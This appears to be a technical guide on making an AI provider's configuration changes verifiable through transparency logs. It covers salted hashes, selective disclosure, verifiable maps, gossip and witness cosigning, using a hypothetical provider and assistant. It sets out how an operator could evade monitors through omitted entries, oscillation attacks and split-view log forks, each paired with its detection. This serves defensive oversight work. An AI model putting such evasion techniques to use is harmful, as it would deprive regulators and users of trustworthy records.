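Logging whole configurations also makes some omissions detectable. Suppose Fernhill changes its routing rules on November 8 and logs nothing. If entry 212 then gives the true routing hash, it differs from the hash in entry 211, but the `changed` list does not mention routing. A monitor's software can detect that mismatch automatically. To avoid the mismatch, Fernhill would have to keep logging the old routing hash, which would put a false signed statement in every later entry. It therefore makes sense to log the whole configuration with a list of what changed, as entry 212 does.

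### One encoding before hashing

Fernhill's servers and an outside monitor have to get the same hash from the same configuration. JSON, the text format of entry 212, does not guarantee that. These two lines mean the same thing to a program that reads them:

```
{"version": "7", "threshold": 0.80}
{"threshold":0.8,"version":"7"}
```

Their bytes differ, so their hashes differ too. A canonical encoding allows only one way to write any given data. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, 2020) defines one for JSON. It removes the spaces between elements, sorts the field names at every level, writes numbers the way JavaScript does, and encodes the result as UTF-8, the usual way of turning text into bytes. Under these rules, both lines above become the second one.

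Some traps remain for whoever designs the entry:

- JCS drops trailing zeros, so the number 0.80 becomes 0.8. It also rounds: 333333333.33333329 becomes 333333333.3333333. Rundgren and colleagues recommend storing numbers as text when an application needs more precision. Entry 212 does this for its threshold, but "0.9" and "0.90" are then different values, so Fernhill has to fix the number of decimals.
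- JCS keeps lists in their original order. If two servers list the same classifiers in different orders, their hashes will differ unless Fernhill adds a sorting rule.
- JCS leaves characters as it finds them. A computer can store "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, so two prompts that look identical on screen may have different hashes.

*Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same precaution to requests that language models make to external tools. Their system encodes each request canonically, then hashes it, signs it and records it in a Merkle tree log.

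Canonical encoding matters when someone rebuilds the data from another source, for example when a server hashes its own live settings and compares the result with the log. A verifier who only checks Fernhill's signature doesn't need it, provided the log keeps the exact bytes that Fernhill signed.

### Full text, hash or escrow

Recording the full text is the best choice for the prompt, because anyone can then compare version 42 with version 41 and try out both wordings. Anthropic already publishes its chat prompts, so the commercial risk seems tolerable. The classifier's threshold is more sensitive, because someone with a harmful request can use it to work out how far to soften the request to get past the classifier.

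A bare hash works well for model weights because nobody can guess a file of that size. It can also work for a long prompt, and WhatsApp logs prompt hashes. But if the hidden prompt differs from a published one by only a word or two, an outsider can try likely edits until one matches the hash.

A hash of the threshold alone does not keep the threshold secret. Even in steps of 0.001, there are only 1,001 possible values from 0.000 to 1.000, and a laptop can try them all in well under a second.

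The remedy is a salt, the long random string that any commitment to a guessable value needs. A 16-bit salt gives only 65,536 × 1,001 combinations, about 66 million, which a laptop can try in a minute or so. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025) suggests 128 random bits, which gives about 3.4 × 10^41 combinations, far more than anyone could try. It also requires a separate salt for each field. If two fields shared a salt, revealing the first field would expose the second to guessing.

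The public learns very little from a salted hash, so somebody else has to read the value. In an escrowed entry, the hash is public, but only selected reviewers, such as a regulator or an outside auditor, see the value. It is safer for the reviewer to receive the value and its salt when Fernhill logs the change, and to recompute the hash straight away. If Fernhill instead kept both until asked, it might lose the salt, or claim to have lost it, and then nobody could check the hash.

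Camargo points out that the hashes let authorised auditors check whether a configuration changed between evaluation and production, without publishing its contents. A reviewer can also vouch for a partial disclosure. For example, Fernhill could announce that it had raised the threshold and that Wren would refuse fewer requests, and a reviewer who held the old and new values could confirm this. For most readers, the direction of the change matters more than the exact number. They still have to trust the reviewer, and Fernhill should not choose that person on its own.

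For Wren, a reasonable division would be:

| Field | How to publish it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Service, surface, start time, previous entry | Full text | Readers need these to place the entry |
| Prompt, tools, defaults, roles, reason | Full text | Readers can test or question them |
| Model weights, build | Bare hash | Too large to guess |
| Threshold, routing rules | Salted hash, with the content in escrow | Sensitive and possibly guessable |

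### Revealing one field at a time

If Fernhill hashed all its hidden fields together, it could not prove the threshold to a reviewer without also showing the routing rules. Fett and colleagues solved this problem for digital identity documents, so that people can prove their date of birth without revealing their address. The method hashes each field separately. For Wren's threshold it works like this:

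1. Fernhill makes a short list of a fresh salt, a field name and the value: `["kR7x...", "value", "0.90"]`.
2. It encodes the list as a string of plain characters and hashes that string.
3. It puts the hash into the entry in place of the value, and signs the entry.
4. To reveal the threshold, it gives the reviewer the encoded string. The reviewer hashes it and looks for the result in the signed entry.

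The threshold line in the public entry then reads:

```
"threshold": { "_sd": ["Jf3w..."] }
```

The reviewer learns nothing about the routing rules, which have their own salt and hash. This step needs no canonical encoding because the reviewer hashes the string exactly as it arrived.

The method normally hides a field's name along with its value. That protects privacy in an identity document, but in a configuration log it would mean monitors couldn't tell a threshold from a routing rule. Fernhill avoids this by leaving the outer name, `threshold`, in plain text. Fett and colleagues forbid hiding anything that a verifier needs to judge whether a document is valid, such as its issuer or expiry date. In Wren's entry, the service, surface, start time and previous entry should also stay visible.

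Fernhill also has to decide when to change the salts. If every entry used new salts, all the hidden hashes would change each time, and a monitor could not tell which values had changed. Fernhill could instead copy the old hash for as long as a value stays the same. An unchanged hash would then prove that the routing rules did not change on November 10. A new hash would not strictly prove that the threshold changed, since Fernhill could have hashed the same value with a new salt. Copying still seems the better rule, because the log exists to expose changes.

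An entry can also include decoys, which are hashes of random numbers that don't represent any field. They conceal the number of hidden fields, which might help if the mere appearance of a new classifier would warn the people it is meant to catch. But Fernhill could also hide a real setting by claiming that its hash is a decoy. To rule this out, Fernhill can give the reviewer the random number behind each decoy, and the reviewer can check that it produces the published hash.

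### Signing the entry in a standard format

The finished entry needs a signature that other people's software can verify. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) defines a general architecture for this called SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published the document in June 2026 as RFC 9943, a Proposed Standard.

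SCITT's basic unit is the signed statement, which consists of a header, a payload and a signature over both. The header must name an issuer and a subject. Fernhill would be the issuer, Wren's consumer app the subject, and entry 212 the payload. A verifier can collect every statement with that issuer and subject to get Wren's history. If the payload is too large or too sensitive to send to the log, the issuer can sign a hash of it instead, which suits escrowed entries as long as the hash is salted.

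The log operator checks the signature and then applies its registration policy, the rules for what it accepts. Wren's log could, for example, reject any entry without a start time or an approver. The operator has to record the policy in the log too, so that auditors can repeat the checks later. Once the statement is in the log, the operator supplies a signed inclusion proof, which anyone can verify offline. (SCITT calls this proof a receipt. It shows that a statement is in the log, and does not link an AI system's answer to a configuration.)

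SCITT lets its users decide what the payload contains, so providers would still have to agree on fields like the ones in entry 212. *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) proposed a way to fit records of AI decisions into SCITT, but that draft specified no data format and expired in July 2026. The tools for hiding single fields are more developed. *Selective Disclosure CBOR Web Tokens (SD-CWT)* (Prorock, Steele and colleagues, 2026), a draft from an IETF working group, adapts the method of Fett and colleagues to the compact binary format that SCITT uses.

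Birkholz and colleagues caution that statements may appear in the log in a different order than the issuer signed them, unless the registration policy guarantees otherwise. Entry 212 therefore includes its own number, its start time and the hash of entry 211.

In SCITT, an issuer corrects a mistaken entry by registering a new statement about the same subject. If Anthropic had logged its faulty Claude Code change of March 2026, it could have corrected the entry this way once it found the bug, and both statements would have stayed in the log.

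## Proving which configuration is live now

Suppose Fernhill replaces Wren's prompt version 42 with version 43 on November 24 and logs the change as entry 213. A customer then asks which configuration is live. Fernhill sends entry 212 with a valid inclusion proof, and every check succeeds because entry 212 is in the log. The inclusion proof does not rule out a newer entry, and neither does the hash of entry 211 inside entry 212, because it refers only to an earlier entry.

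Valsorda, in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, acknowledges the same limitation in a directory of encryption keys built on an ordinary log. The customer can work around it by downloading every later entry and looking for one about Wren. Monitors do this anyway, but it is a lot of work for a phone to get one answer from a large log. A verifiable map provides that answer with a short proof.

### Looking up a name

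A verifiable map is a Merkle tree in which a name determines the position of its leaf. The version in transparency.dev's white paper of 2015 has 2^256 positions, one for each possible SHA-256 hash. Suppose Fernhill configures Wren separately for each surface, region and price tier, so that the customer's configuration has the name `wren/consumer-app/eu/free`. The lookup works like this:

1. The customer hashes the name, which gives a string of 256 bits.
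2. Starting at the root, the customer follows the bits down the tree, going left for a 0 and right for a 1. After 256 levels this leads to the only leaf where the name can be.
3. Fernhill sends the content of that leaf, here the hash of entry 213, and the neighbouring hash at each level.
4. The customer hashes upwards from the leaf, as with an inclusion proof, and compares the result with the signed root of the map.

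Fernhill can't send entry 212 this time, because the leaf holds only one value and the root commits to it. The proof still shows only what Fernhill recorded, which may differ from what its servers are running.

No computer could store 2^256 leaves, but nearly all of them are empty. Empty branches of the same height have the same hash, which anyone can compute in advance, so Fernhill can leave those hashes out of the proof. In a map with 40 names, a typical path has about six non-empty neighbours, so the proof needs about 192 bytes of hashes.

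The same method can prove that a name has no configuration. This toy map has three-bit positions and three names:

```
                       root
                  0 /        \ 1
                 A              B
             0 /   \ 1      0 /   \ 1
          empty     C      empty    D
                0 /   \ 1       0 /   \ 1
            app/eu   app/us  api/eu   empty
```

If the name `app/uk` hashes to 101, the path goes right and then left, into an empty branch. Fernhill sends A and D. The customer joins the known hash of an empty branch with D to get B, joins A with B, and compares the result with the signed root. If there were a leaf at 101, the comparison would fail. If Wren answers questions in the UK while the map shows no configuration there, this proof gives the customer signed evidence that Fernhill omitted one.

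The customer and Fernhill must write the name identically. `EU` and `eu` hash to different positions, and a proof of absence for the wrong spelling would be valid but misleading. The customer must also know every part of the name. *Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026) gives the example of a messaging service that translates a username into an internal ID before looking it up. If nothing authenticates that translation, the operator can substitute the ID of an account it controls. Fernhill could do something similar if its names contained an internal code such as `t7`, because it could give each customer any code it chose.

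### Why each version of the map goes into a log

Entries can only be added to the end of a log, and a consistency proof checks that this rule was followed. A map of current configurations has no such rule, because its values are supposed to change. Even if a map only ever gained names, checking that M new names had been added to N existing ones would be too much work for most phones, because it would take on the order of M log N hashes, according to transparency.dev's *Verifying Evolution of Logs vs Maps*.

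A map alone makes it easier for Fernhill to deceive a customer. It could show the customer a false root on Tuesday and the true root on Wednesday, and the customer couldn't detect the switch. With a log, once Fernhill shows a customer a false version, it has to keep that customer on the false version forever, because no consistency proof can link it to the true one.

The usual solution is a log-backed map. Fernhill records its configuration changes in a log, computes the map from that log by a fixed rule, and records each map root in a second log, along with the number of the first log's entries it covers. A monitor starts with an empty map, applies the entries in order, and compares its root with each one Fernhill logged. Customers accept only roots from the second log, so they rely on the same roots that monitors have checked, provided witnesses have countersigned the second log's tree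 heads.

For Wren, the rule could be that each new entry replaces the value in the leaf for its name. To return to prompt version 42, Fernhill would then have to log a new entry instead of pointing the leaf back at entry 212. If Fernhill logs a change at 13:50 that takes effect at 14:00, the leaf will hold the wrong value for ten minutes, so the customer's software should read the `starts` field and use the previous entry until the start time.

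The software also has to check the date of the tree head. Otherwise Fernhill could send a map root from before November 24 that still lists entry 212 as current, and all the hashes would match. McMillion's design has applications reject answers older than a set limit. Valsorda initially left a freshness check out of the keyserver's monitoring tool, and notes that adding one takes about 15 lines of code. Even with this check, "live now" only means live as of when the operator last published a tree head.

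### Changes made and undone between two looks

Suppose a customer looks up Wren at 9:00 and 17:00 and gets entry 213 both times. At noon, Fernhill publishes a map with a different value in that leaf, then changes it back five minutes later. All the map roots are in the log. Anyone who looks up Wren at 12:02 receives a valid proof of a value that the first customer never sees. *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) calls this an oscillation attack. The operator gives people who only look up a name a value that is missing from the consistent history it shows to people who audit that name.

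So somebody has to check every version of the map. Engineers have worked on this problem mostly for messaging apps, where they call it key transparency. An app such as WhatsApp keeps a directory of its users' public encryption keys. If the app secretly replaced Alice's key with one of its own, it could read messages meant for her. Alice's phone has a record of the keys it created, so it can detect a false one by looking up her name in the directory.

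*CONIKS* (Melara, Blankstein and colleagues, 2014) showed that a phone could monitor its own entry with less than 20 kB of downloads a day, even if the provider had billions of users. In CONIKS, though, a new key overwrites the old one, so the phone has to check every snapshot of the directory to be sure that nobody changed its key and then changed it back.

SEEMless, a 2019 design, gives each new key a version number and its own leaf. Nothing is overwritten, so a key that the operator added and then withdrew would leave a trace. An outsider can also audit the whole tree by checking that it has only gained leaves. In *Auditing Key Transparency*, Galicer, Meunier and Lewi credit a later design, Parakeet, with making SEEMless practical at scale in 2023, the year WhatsApp launched its own directory.

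### What an auditor can check without seeing the values

The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare audits WhatsApp's directory. Meunier and Galicer describe two checks in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*. For each new version, WhatsApp sends a counter, the previous root and the new root. Cloudflare checks that the counter follows the last one and that it has not already signed a different root for that number, then adds a timestamp and its signature. The second check takes more computing, so Cloudflare does it later. It fetches the changes and verifies that they turn the old tree into the new one without altering or removing any leaf.

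WhatsApp publishes a new version every 30 seconds, and the auditor has to keep up. Galicer and colleagues report that when publication failed, the backlog of updates made the proofs six times larger, more than Cloudflare had provisioned for.

Cloudflare sees only hashes, not names, phone numbers or keys. It can confirm that WhatsApp added a leaf without changing the old ones, but it can't tell whether Alice asked for the new key. An auditor of Wren's map could likewise confirm that Fernhill had not dropped or replaced the salted hash of an old threshold, without learning the threshold.

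McMillion notes that an auditor also learns how many changes the operator makes and when, and that operators may add fake changes to hide the real rate. A configuration log should not allow fake changes, because the public has good reason to know how often a provider changes its system.

### The KEYTRANS drafts

The IETF's KEYTRANS working group is turning these designs into a standard. The IETF's *Key Transparency (keytrans)* page listed the architecture document as having the group's consensus in mid-2026. The more detailed *Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2026) was still a working draft on November 2.

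Like SEEMless, KEYTRANS stores each version of a name under its own leaf. It logs the map's root, with a timestamp, whenever the map changes. To find the newest version, the user's software looks up versions 0, 1, 3, 7 and so on until one is missing, then does a binary search between that version and the last one it found. If Wren's newest version is 213, the software finds every version it tries up to 127 but not 255. It then tries 191, 223, 207, 215, 211, 213 and 214. These sixteen lookups prove that 213 exists and 214 does not. The operator can't use the same root to prove to anyone else that a different version is the newest.

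KEYTRANS suits a configuration log poorly in some ways. It lets operators set a lifetime after which older versions expire, so they can delete data they no longer need. Fernhill should leave this off, since a researcher may want to know in 2029 what Wren's prompt was in 2026. McMillion and Linker also warn that users who keep no record between visits gain almost nothing over checking the signatures of the operator and any third party. Most people who would open Wren in a browser probably keep no such record.

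The larger difficulty is that KEYTRANS relies on each name's owner to monitor it. McMillion defines an owner as someone who either makes all the changes to a name or must be told of all of them. Fernhill can't usefully monitor itself, and its customers, unlike Alice, have no list of their own to compare with the log.

A log-backed map fits this situation better because checking it requires no private knowledge. If Fernhill changes Wren's leaf at noon and restores it at 12:05, either both changes appear in the log, where everyone can read them, or the noon root will not match the one that monitors compute. One honest monitor can find the mismatch, and Fernhill's signed root is the evidence. *Transparency Dictionaries with Succinct Proofs of Correct Operation*, by Tzialla, Kothapalli and colleagues, describes Verdict, a research system that replaces this recomputation with a short proof that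 the operator applied each update correctly. Fernhill would not need Verdict, because recomputing the map takes little computation at a few hundred changes a day.

### Does a provider with tens of services need a map?

The table adapts a comparison in transparency.dev's white paper to configurations.

| Task | Log alone | Map alone | Log-backed map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the newest entry for a name | Read every entry | No proof that the root is current | Short proof |
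| Show that a name has no entry | Read every entry | Short proof | Short proof |
| Show that nobody rewrote the history | Short proof | Not feasible for most users | Short proof for the logs, recomputation for the map |

A map alone is a poor choice for any provider. Whether to add one to a log depends mainly on the number of names. Suppose Fernhill runs 40 services, changes each ten times a day, and logs 20 kilobytes per change. A monitor then downloads 8 megabytes a day, or 2.9 gigabytes a year, which fits easily on a laptop. Business customers could download the log themselves or rely on a monitor they trust.

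Even without a map, Fernhill could prove to a phone which configuration is newest. Each log entry could include a table listing the hash of the current entry for each of the 40 services. At about 70 bytes a row, the table would add 2.8 kilobytes. The phone would take a fresh tree head for a log of size n, request the entry at position n − 1 with its inclusion proof, and read Wren's row. Because the proof depends on the position, Fernhill could not pass off an older entry as the last one. Monitors would check that each table differed from the previous one only in the rows for services that the new entry changed.

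Including the table in every entry stops working well when there are many names. With 40 services, 30 regions and 4 price tiers, there are 4,800 names, and the table would add 336 kilobytes to each entry. A map proof for the same number of names needs about 13 hashes, or 416 bytes. It seems sensible to start with the log and the table, and to add a map once there are thousands of names. Waiting does little harm, since anyone can compute the map from the existing log, and an outside organisation could run it.

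A verifiable index may eventually be a simpler option. Hutchinson's *Verifiable Indexes for a More Usable Transparency Ecosystem* compares it to the index at the back of a book. It takes a search term and returns the matching places in a log, with proof that none are missing. In December 2025, Valsorda expected it to be ready for production before the end of 2026. But the project's description, transparency.dev's *Verifiable Index*, calls it an experiment, so Fernhill should not depend on it yet.

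### Software and proof sizes

Older log software computes a proof for each request. Newer logs publish the Merkle tree as static files called tiles, each containing a block of hashes. The user's software fetches the tiles it needs and builds the proof itself. According to transparency.dev's *Tile-Based Transparency Logs*, the main advantage is that a full tile never changes, so ordinary web caches can store and serve it. Fernhill could host such a log much as it hosts images.

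Trillian, Google's older log software, is in maintenance mode, and its project page now directs new operators to Tessera, a library for tiled logs. Tessera handles more than 10,000 new entries a second on an ordinary file system, according to transparency.dev's *Tessera v1.0 is here*. Fernhill would add 400 a day. Tessera also collects witness signatures. Valsorda used it to add a log, private email addresses and witnesses to the keyserver in under 500 lines of code. He considers the design of the log entry the most important part of the work.

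Sigstore also used Tessera to rebuild its public log as Rekor v2. A provider that doesn't want to run its own log could submit its signed entries there. But Rekor v2 stores hashes and signatures, not documents, so Fernhill would still have to publish the text of each entry elsewhere and keep it available.

Proofs stay small in any of these systems. An inclusion proof needs about one hash for each doubling of the log's size, so a log of about a million entries (2^20) needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. At 400 entries a day, Fernhill would take almost seven years to reach a million entries. A billion entries would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. A consistency proof for a million entries needs at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

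Tiles are larger than the proof built from them. In the common format, a full tile holds 256 hashes, or 8 kilobytes, and covers eight levels of the tree. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, the phone needs two full tiles and a small one for the top of the tree. Together they take up about 17 kilobytes, less than the 20-kilobyte configuration entry. The phone can download less if it already has some of the tiles.

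## Stopping a log from showing different histories to different people

The proofs described so far show that a log is consistent with itself, but they don't show that Fernhill keeps only one log. To show different people different histories, called a split view, Fernhill needs two copies of the log that are identical up to some entry and then differ.

### Two histories that both check out

Suppose Wren's app stops working unless the current system prompt has an entry in the log. On December 1, Fernhill wants to add a line to the prompt for users in one region: "When users ask about medicines, recommend our partner pharmacy." It has to log the change for the app's sake, but it would rather the health regulator didn't see it. The log has 500 entries at this point. Fernhill copies it and continues each copy differently:

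```
            entries 0 to 499, identical in both copies
                /                              \
  copy A: the regulator             copy B: users in the region
  500  new server build             500  prompt with pharmacy line
  501  new server build             501  new server build
  size 502, root 7d1c...            size 502, root e09a...
```

The regulator saved the tree head for size 500 and asks for a consistency proof to size 502. The proof is valid because copy A extends the first 500 entries. The regulator reads both new entries and finds nothing of interest. Meanwhile, a phone in the region requests an inclusion proof for the new prompt and gets a valid one from copy B. If the phone also saved the tree head for size 500, its consistency proof passes too. Fernhill signed the tree heads for both copies, so both signatures verify.

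The deception is showing people different logs, since Fernhill could have given one region a different prompt and logged it where everyone could read it.

The scheme can be exposed because Fernhill has signed two different roots for size 502. An honest log has only one root at each size, so anyone who holds both tree heads can prove that Fernhill forked its log. But the regulator has one and the phone has the other, and the log provides no way to compare them.

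### Gossip

Clients and monitors gossip by exchanging the tree heads they have received and checking that these all belong to one history. Chuat, Szalachowski and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Gossip Protocols for Verifying the Consistency of Certificate Logs*, used websites as go-betweens. A browser attaches its latest tree head to an ordinary request, and the website replies with one that it may have received from another visitor, so people can exchange tree heads without contacting each other.

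The recipient can check, without contacting the log, that tree heads of the same size have the same root and that a later tree head does not cover fewer entries than an earlier one. For tree heads of different sizes, the recipient also requests a consistency proof from the log. If the proof is valid, the recipient can discard the smaller tree head, because the larger one commits to the same entries. This keeps storage small. In a second version of the protocol, each message contains two tree heads and the consistency proof between them, which reduces the number of connections to the log. It also shows that the log is at fault if two valid messages contradict each other, because the log must have signed the contradictory tree heads.

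*Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) proposed that routers collect the tree heads that pass through them unencrypted. Doing this at a few well-connected points would cover many internet users, but it would detect a split view only after it had happened.

Exchanging tree heads reveals little about anyone, since many people hold the same one. Checking individual certificates creates the privacy problem. When a log accepts a certificate, it returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), which is a promise to include the certificate within a set time. If a browser checks with the log that the certificate was included, it also reveals which site the user is visiting. *SoK* (Meiklejohn, DeBlasio and colleagues, 2022), a survey of ways around the problem, explains that these checks would reveal the user's browsing history to the log over time. Reporting a missing certificate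 to the browser's maker raises a similar privacy problem. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) describes this as especially troubling because the reports would mainly concern non-public sites.

By 2020, gossip had "next to no deployment in the wild", according to a source that Meiklejohn and colleagues quote in *Think Global, Act Local*. They say this is because the proposals required major changes to internet infrastructure, communication between many different parties, or a blockchain.

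Gossip compares tree heads, so it cannot reveal that a log promised to include a certificate and then left it out of every copy. In *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, Treitz (2026) used an automated prover to test whether Certificate Transparency can always identify who is responsible for a false certificate. The basic system can do so only if the log is honest. Adding gossip does not remove that assumption, but auditing SCTs, the log's signed promises to include certificates, can.

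None of the major browsers Treitz examined checks for itself that a certificate is in the log. Chrome, Firefox and Safari instead require SCTs from at least two log operators, from a list of seven or eight they trust. An attacker therefore needs the help of two operators.

Chrome also audits a sample of SCTs. It began with users who had turned on Enhanced Safe Browsing, an optional security setting, and DeBlasio (2021), in *Chrome's next stage of SCT auditing*, announced a plan to extend this to everyone who had not opted out of Safe Browsing altogether. By October 2023 there were three levels, which DeBlasio set out in the discussion thread *How does the certificate transparency check in Chrome work?* (Wang, 2022):

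- With Enhanced Safe Browsing, Chrome picks a small share of connections and sends Google the certificate, its SCTs and the site's name.
- With the default setting, Chrome first makes a lookup that does not tell Google which one of a group of SCTs it is asking about. It sends the details only if Google should know the SCT and doesn't.
- With Safe Browsing off, Chrome audits nothing.

By default, a browser can send at most three such reports in its lifetime, according to *Questions about SCT Auditing in Chrome* (Thompson, 2024). The web's defence against a dishonest log therefore depends heavily on one company's sampling.

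Gossip would be easier for Wren. Requesting Wren's current configuration reveals only that the phone's owner uses Wren, which Fernhill already knows. The app could show the latest tree head on its settings page, and customers, journalists and the regulator could compare tree heads by email. This backup takes little effort and is worth having, but it works only if two people who were shown different histories compare their tree heads. By then, users may have had the pharmacy line for weeks.

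### Witness cosigning

Witnesses compare tree heads before anyone relies on them. Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) proposed in *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* that software should reject any statement from an important authority, such as a certificate authority or an update service, until a diverse group of witnesses had also signed it. In their prototype, more than 8,000 witnesses jointly signed a statement in under two seconds.

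Those witnesses had to interact to produce a joint signature. Because a log needs far fewer witnesses, Meiklejohn and colleagues had each one sign separately and the client count the signatures. Sigsum, an open-source project for logging signed checksums of software, built a variant of witness cosigning into its logs from the start.

A common protocol now exists, so that any log can use any witness. It comes from C2SP, a community project that publishes cryptographic specifications. Under its *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, Fernhill would get a signature on copy A as follows:

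1. Fernhill signs the tree head for size 502 and sends it to the witness, together with the size that the witness last signed, here 500, and a consistency proof between the two.
2. The witness looks up the log's name in its list of known logs and checks Fernhill's signature.
3. It compares the old size in the request with its own record. If they differ, it replies with the size it has on record, and Fernhill has to send a proof from there.
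4. It checks the consistency proof. If the old and new sizes are the same, it checks that the roots are identical.
5. It saves the new tree head, and only then returns its signature with the time.
6. Fernhill attaches the signature to the tree head. Phones can check it offline and never have to contact the witness.

If Fernhill then sends the same witness copy B, the witness refuses it because the size is again 502 but the root is different. If Fernhill first adds an entry to copy B, it needs a consistency proof from copy A at size 502 to copy B at size 503, and no such proof exists. The witness may also keep the rejected request, which contains Fernhill's signature and could be evidence of the fork.

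An implementer can get step 5 wrong. Suppose requests for sizes 510 and 520 arrive together, and the witness checks both against its record before saving either. If it saves 520 and then 510, its record no longer covers ten entries it already signed for, and it could later sign a different version of them. The protocol therefore requires the witness to check the old size and save the new tree head in one step that no other request can interrupt.

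Witnesses don't read the entries, so they would sign a tree head that covers the pharmacy line as readily as any other. Monitors still have to find the line and object to it. Not reading entries also lets the same witness serve logs of phone firmware, Go modules and AI configurations.

### How many signatures are enough

If there is only one witness, Fernhill has to corrupt only that witness. With several, the client needs a quorum rule, which sets how many witnesses must sign a tree head before the client accepts it. Let n be the number of witnesses, k the number of signatures required, and f the number of corrupt witnesses, which will sign anything. Suppose Fernhill has collected k signatures on copy A and k on copy B.

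1. That makes 2k signatures from only n witnesses, so at least 2k − n witnesses signed both copies.
2. An honest witness signs at most one of them, because neither copy extends the other. Everyone who signed both is therefore corrupt, which means that 2k − n is at most f.
3. If 2k − n is greater than f, this is impossible. Two conflicting histories therefore cannot both pass if

2k > n + f

For seven witnesses, the rule gives these choices:

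| Signatures required | Corrupt witnesses tolerated | Offline witnesses tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 of 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 of 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 7 of 7 | 6 | 0 |

Requiring signatures from a simple majority of witnesses gives weak protection. If four of seven must sign, a single corrupt witness can sign both copies while three honest witnesses sign copy A and the other three sign copy B. If five must sign and two witnesses are corrupt, the two copies can't both get enough signatures, because each needs three honest ones and only five witnesses are honest. With three corrupt witnesses, both copies could get enough, since the four honest witnesses could split two and two.

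Requiring signatures from five of seven witnesses tolerates two corrupt witnesses or two offline ones. But if two corrupt witnesses refuse to sign, all five honest ones have to be online. Meiklejohn and colleagues derive the same result for any group of 3f + 1 witnesses, where f is the number of corrupt witnesses tolerated, and they consider perfect uptime unrealistic. If each witness is offline 1% of the time, independently of the others, Fernhill will fail to get five signatures about once in 29,000 attempts, or about once in 20 if two witnesses refuse to sign.

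Adding two witnesses helps a lot. Requiring six of nine still tolerates two corrupt witnesses, because twice six is more than nine plus two. Even if both refuse to sign, an attempt fails only about once in 500. Five of seven is a sensible minimum, but six of nine is better if Fernhill can find enough witnesses.

The formula counts witnesses as if each had a separate owner. Three witnesses run by one company can all be corrupted together, so a client should count them as one. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a similar counting error in sigstore-go, a library for checking Sigstore signatures. The library could count the same log more than once, so a single compromised log could satisfy a rule that required several.

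Everyone also has to choose from the same n witnesses. If phones trust one group of seven and the regulator trusts a separate group, Fernhill can show copy B to the phones' witnesses and copy A to the regulator's, and no honest witness will see both. Replacing witnesses creates a milder form of this problem. If Fernhill swaps three of its seven at once while some phones still use the old list, the two lists together name ten witnesses, so two groups of five may not overlap. If it swaps only one, the lists name eight, and any two groups of five share at least two members, which still protects against one corrupt witness.

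A new witness is also easier to fool, because it has no earlier tree head to compare with and will accept the first one it receives from a log it is configured to witness. It should start from a tree head that the existing witnesses have already signed.

Sigsum gives each list of witnesses a name, which makes it easier for people to agree on one. Rudberg (2026) explains in *Named policies for Sigsum* that the project does not change a named policy after releasing it. If the witnesses change, the new list gets a new name, so a phone and a regulator that use the same name should be applying the same rule.

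The timestamps on witness signatures also make it harder for Fernhill to pass off an old tree head as current. An honest witness that has signed size 502 will not later sign size 500. If five of the seven witnesses must sign and at most two are corrupt, a regulator that requires five signatures from the past hour can be at most an hour behind any tree head that phones accept. This again assumes that the regulator and the phones use the same witnesses. The C2SP protocol notes that monitors may need more signatures than clients do, but it doesn't specify how they should get them.

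### Public witnesses in 2026

In December 2026, a provider would have trouble finding seven independent, reliable witnesses. The witness software works and several organisations run it, but mostly as a test service.

Google's TrustFabric team, which develops much of the software for these logs, started with OmniWitness, a program that volunteers ran to witness several existing logs. Keeping the volunteers' software and lists of logs up to date was difficult, so the team then built ArmoredWitness, a small device that a custodian can plug in and largely leave alone. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* counts 15 devices with trusted custodians, but only one "reputational unit" behind them, TrustFabric. Under the quorum rule, a cautious client would treat all 15 as a single witness.

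Other witnesses are available on similar terms:

- Google was running development and staging witnesses in April 2026 and was still preparing one for production.
- IPng Networks, a small network operator, has load-tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs and promises to support it until December 2029. In November 2026, its *Certificate Transparency* page described the production witness as under construction, with no launch date.
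- The staging witness of Geomys, a firm of open-source maintainers, has uptime monitoring, but *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns that an outage will not page anyone.

These witnesses take their lists of logs from a shared directory, witness-network.org, so Fernhill could apply once and have several of them watch its log.

Sigsum has a policy for production use, with witnesses run by Glasklar Teknik, Mullvad VPN and Tillitis. Rudberg acknowledges that all three companies have the same parent. Sigstore planned to add witnesses to its new log, and *Rekor v2 GA* gives this plan as one reason for accepting a delay of a few seconds per entry. But Sigstore's public service will keep the older Rekor v1 as the default for the foreseeable future.

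Chrome may do the most to spread the use of countersigned logs. For certificates meant to withstand quantum computers, it plans to require a signature from the issuing authority, which keeps its own log, and another from a mirror, a full copy of the log run by a separate organisation. DeBlasio (2026), in *Welcome to mtcs@, and what we hope MTCs will look like*, describes these plans as not yet final. Clements (2026), in *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store*, said that organisations could apply from July to have their test signers included. If the plan goes ahead, countersigned logs will become a routine part of web browsing, and more organisations will have staff who know how to run them.

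### Who should run the log, and who should watch it

An operator has to store every entry, answer requests and stay online. A witness needs only a signing key and one saved tree head per log. Reviewers of escrowed entries must be able to understand a secret threshold and keep it secret. An organisation may suit one of these roles but not another.

| Candidate | Independence from the provider | Uptime | Access to escrowed content | Legal exposure | Funding |
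|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | None | High | Already has it | Its signed entries can be used against it | Its own budget |
| Contracted infrastructure firm | Limited, since the provider pays | High | Possible by contract | Mostly contractual | Fees |
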